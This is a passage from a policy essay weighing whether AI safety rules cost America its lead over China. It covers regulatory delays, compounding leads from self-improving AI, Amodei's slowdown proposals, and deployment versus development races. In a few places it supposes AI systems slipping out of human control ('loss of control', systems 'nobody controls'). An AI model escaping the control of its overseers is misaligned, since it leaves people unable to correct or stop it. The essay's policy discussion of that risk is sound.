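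The example is not conclusive. Four months is a short time to build a model like R1, so DeepSeek may already have been working on reasoning models. Keeping o1 private would not have protected the secret forever either, since researchers change jobs, and Arbel and Tokson themselves think American companies' security is often too weak to stop a determined foreign state. Still, the release probably helped DeepSeek, while OpenAI gained customers and publicity. That may have been a good trade for OpenAI, but it is hard to see how it helped the United States in a race with China.

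### Do rules slow development much?

Companies complain, sometimes rightly, that compliance takes money from research, that reviews delay products, and that founders and investors move to countries with fewer rules. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small ones.

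Abiri's examples of helpful regulation are less persuasive than this concession:

- Financial firms that tested products under the supervision of Britain's regulator got to market 40 percent faster. But the comparison is with the regulator's normal procedure, not with having no rules.
- IBM cleared data for use much faster after adopting standards for recording where it came from. Abiri does not mention any law that made it do so.
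- In one survey, 57 percent of institutional investors named clear rules as the main thing that would make a market grow. The market was digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.
- The typical American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms. This is a real achievement, but a 9.9-month review of every AI model would take longer than the whole American lead over China.

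China's own rules are better evidence. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, and the assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by roughly six months. Yet Chinese models closed most of the gap with American models on Arena during this period. The rules cover products for the public, so companies could keep training models while they waited for approval to launch. Approval also became faster, and most leading Chinese models were approved within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

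*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that safety campaigners' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, against an American advantage in computing power of about ten to one. If a rule reduced American companies' computing power by 2 percent, the advantage would fall to 9.8 to one. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies a little over three months of progress for each doubling, so the United States would lose about three days of progress.

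This arithmetic works for rules that cost money. If a rule makes companies wait, more spending can't recover the lost time, so it matters a great deal whether the rule delays products or research. Under the system Amodei proposed in June, which he modelled on US aircraft regulation, outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Tests like these would delay products while research continued. The waiting period he proposed in November would delay research itself, so anyone worried about China has much more reason to object to it.

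### Does getting ahead make a country safer?

The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace, because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. A big American lead might deter China in this way.

Abiri replies by looking at the dangers over three periods. In the short run, cheap AI helps people spread fakes and break into computers, and without rules on labelling, disclosure and liability, companies can allow this at almost no cost. Within a few years, AI could help far more people make biological weapons. Later, governments could have systems that nobody controls. In each period, a country that removes safeguards to go faster has fewer ways to contain the abilities it builds, which others soon copy.

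But if AI spreads as quickly as Abiri says, national rules also protect people for less time. A law that stops American chatbots from helping someone make a pathogen does less good if, six months later, that person can download a foreign model that will help. Fast spread therefore weakens the case for American rules as well as the case for racing. Abiri answers that governments must cooperate internationally, which is sensible but slow. In the meantime, a six-month delay helps if hospitals and laboratories use it to prepare.

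In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in frontier models would become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Bauschard adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control it.

Whether to delay a release for more testing depends on how much the delay raises the chance of China overtaking America and how much the testing lowers the chance of a serious AI disaster. Suppose an extra month of testing raises the chance of being overtaken from 10 to 12 percent, and the two outcomes would be equally bad. The month is worth it if testing lowers the chance of a disaster by more than two percentage points. If a disaster would be five times as bad as being overtaken, a reduction of more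 than 0.4 points is enough. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so both the officials who say America can't wait and the people who want them to wait are guessing.

### What if leads compound?

All of this would change if AI systems began to build much better ones with little human help. A short lead could then be worth far more than it is today, even if it never got longer. Suppose America stays seven months ahead and the capability of both countries' AI doubles every *D* months. The American systems are then 2^(7/*D*) times as capable as the Chinese ones:

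| Time for capability to double | American advantage from a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times |
| 2 months | 11 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

Capability is not really a single number, but the table shows that the same seven-month lead could be a modest advantage now and an overwhelming one later. Many experts take very fast progress seriously. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

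Arbel and Tokson answer that a durable lead would require exponential growth, but diminishing returns are normal in technology. Each equal improvement in language models has required multiplying computing power by about the same factor, so the amount needed keeps growing. Self-improving AI would also run short of chips, factories and electricity, and China is very good at building power stations. They conclude that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems started improving themselves.

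That conclusion depends heavily on diminishing returns. If both countries' AI kept doubling at the same steady rate, China would stay seven months behind forever, and at one doubling a month its AI would always be 128 times weaker. China would catch up only if American progress slowed. Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026, before METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years. That estimate is evidence of acceleration, though it doesn't show how long it will last.

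Abiri's answer on compounding is weaker. It relies on cases like the Chemical Weapons Convention, where early rules served the countries that accepted them. But chemical weapons can't be used to develop better ones, as AI could be.

Even an enormous American advantage would be temporary unless America used it to stop China, because China would have the same capabilities seven months later. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. A Chinese government that feared losing those weapons might still be quick to use them in a crisis.

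If leads do compound, America has good reason to stay ahead in research, but also to be careful, since AI that improves quickly gives people less time to notice that something has gone wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the case for racing in 2024, wrote in the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of *Situational Awareness* that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He expected the worst dangers if democracies and their rivals were evenly matched and both had to abandon caution. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that he had a similar fear.

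On this view, a lead should be used to slow down, and Amodei thinks it is time to do so. In his September 2026 essay he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks today's models are strong enough, and he would use an extra year or two to study them. His reasoning also counters a common argument against rules, that safety researchers need access to the most advanced systems. That need was a reason to hurry before such systems existed, but they exist now.

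Getting ahead in order to be careful has a drawback, because a leading company accelerates the whole field. Amodei admits this, but says that his strategy does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence, which prompts others to race too, and that a company can set an example on safety from second place.

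Waiting for a bigger lead is risky too. Amodei wrote in November that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic would like a lead of 12 to 24 months. If caution had to wait for a lead that large, it might never begin, which is presumably why Amodei has asked for limits now.

### Racing to develop and racing to deploy

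Whether a race favours early release depends on what the country is trying to win. If the aim is to have the most capable AI first, releasing a model to the public brings in money and usage data, but it also shows competitors what works and gives them answers to train on. The Institute for Progress roughly estimates that this kind of copying has cut the American lead in half.

A company trying to stay ahead of China might sell last year's model and keep the newest for its own research. *America First*, an essay in an online newsletter, argues that releasing new abilities more slowly need not slow progress inside companies very much, and would probably slow open models in other countries. A slower release schedule could then leave America further ahead.

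If the aim is for the world to run on American technology, releasing and exporting AI quickly is the race itself. The main statements about the race don't agree on which aim they have in mind:

| Statement | Aim it assumes |
|---|---|
| A congressional commission, 2024: a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI | Develop it first |
| AI Action Plan, 2025: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" | Deploy it most widely |
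| David Sacks: the world should run on American technology | Deploy it most widely |
| Pete Hegseth: "speed wins" | Deploy it in the armed forces |
| Anthropic, 2026: democracies must lead in "AI development and deployment" | Both |
| President Trump, 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | Impossible to tell |

The Action Plan mixes two kinds of race. Its line about the largest ecosystem is about market share, which several countries can divide and which can change every year. But the plan also compares the contest to the space race, which had a single winner. Amodei rejects the market-share aim altogether. In June he criticised treating AI as trade policy and compared AI to nuclear weapons, which no government is eager to sell.

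In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, an opinion article for the British website UnHerd, Leavy (2026) writes that the race can be won by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's slowdown would threaten both paths.

Leavy has a point about open weights, where China is already ahead. Alibaba's Qwen models were downloaded three billion times in six months, and nobody can recall a model that people have copied to their own computers. A rule that every model must be recallable would therefore push American companies out of that market and leave it to China. This is the best case for lighter rules in a race to deploy, but it only counts against recall requirements. Amodei's June proposal would cover only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, so it would not affect smaller open ones.

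Early release is also only one of the things that win customers. Arbel and Tokson point out that people care about price, response time and reliability as well as intelligence, and that many switch easily between models. If they do, a month's delay loses roughly a month's sales. The delay loses more if businesses that adopt Chinese AI are stuck with it for years, and there is too little evidence to tell which is more common. Either way, launching a ChatGPT upgrade two weeks early for customers in Ohio does very little to win over a developer in Jakarta who wants a free model.

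### Where haste is justified

Cyber-defence is the clearest case. A model that is good at finding security flaws helps attackers and defenders alike. Defenders who get it a few months early can repair flaws, and those repairs still protect them after attackers catch up, so Abiri's evidence that leads fade doesn't count against this benefit. But this is an argument for giving the model quickly to people who run banks, hospitals and power grids, and more slowly to everyone else, roughly as Anthropic did with Mythos. Releasing it to everybody on the same day would remove the defenders' head start.

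A similar reason justifies faster release for some military uses. If the Chinese army fields a new kind of drone swarm, American forces need a defence against it soon, whether or not either side can keep a lasting lead. The Pentagon could gain much of this speed through faster security approvals, without shortening tests.

Hegseth's willingness to accept "imperfect alignment" is much harder to defend, because a weapon that carries out orders incorrectly endangers its own side. Arbel and Tokson warn that racing pushes commanders to hand decisions to machines. They point to Ukraine and Russia, which both use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. A commander in that war who waits may lose soldiers that day, but the United States and China are not at war, so their armies have time to test.

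The race also justifies spending on chips, electricity and the security of American laboratories. These advantages are harder to copy than a training method, and Arbel and Tokson, who reject the idea of a race, accept the spending as ordinary industrial policy. The fear that a lead will grow as AI improves itself is a fair argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a poor one for hurrying a public release, because AI would be improving itself inside the company whether or not the public could buy it.

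Rules on deepfakes or children's safety have almost nothing to do with the race with China. An official who wants to drop a rule on frontier models because of China should be able to say how many weeks of delay the rule causes, and whether it delays research or only launches.
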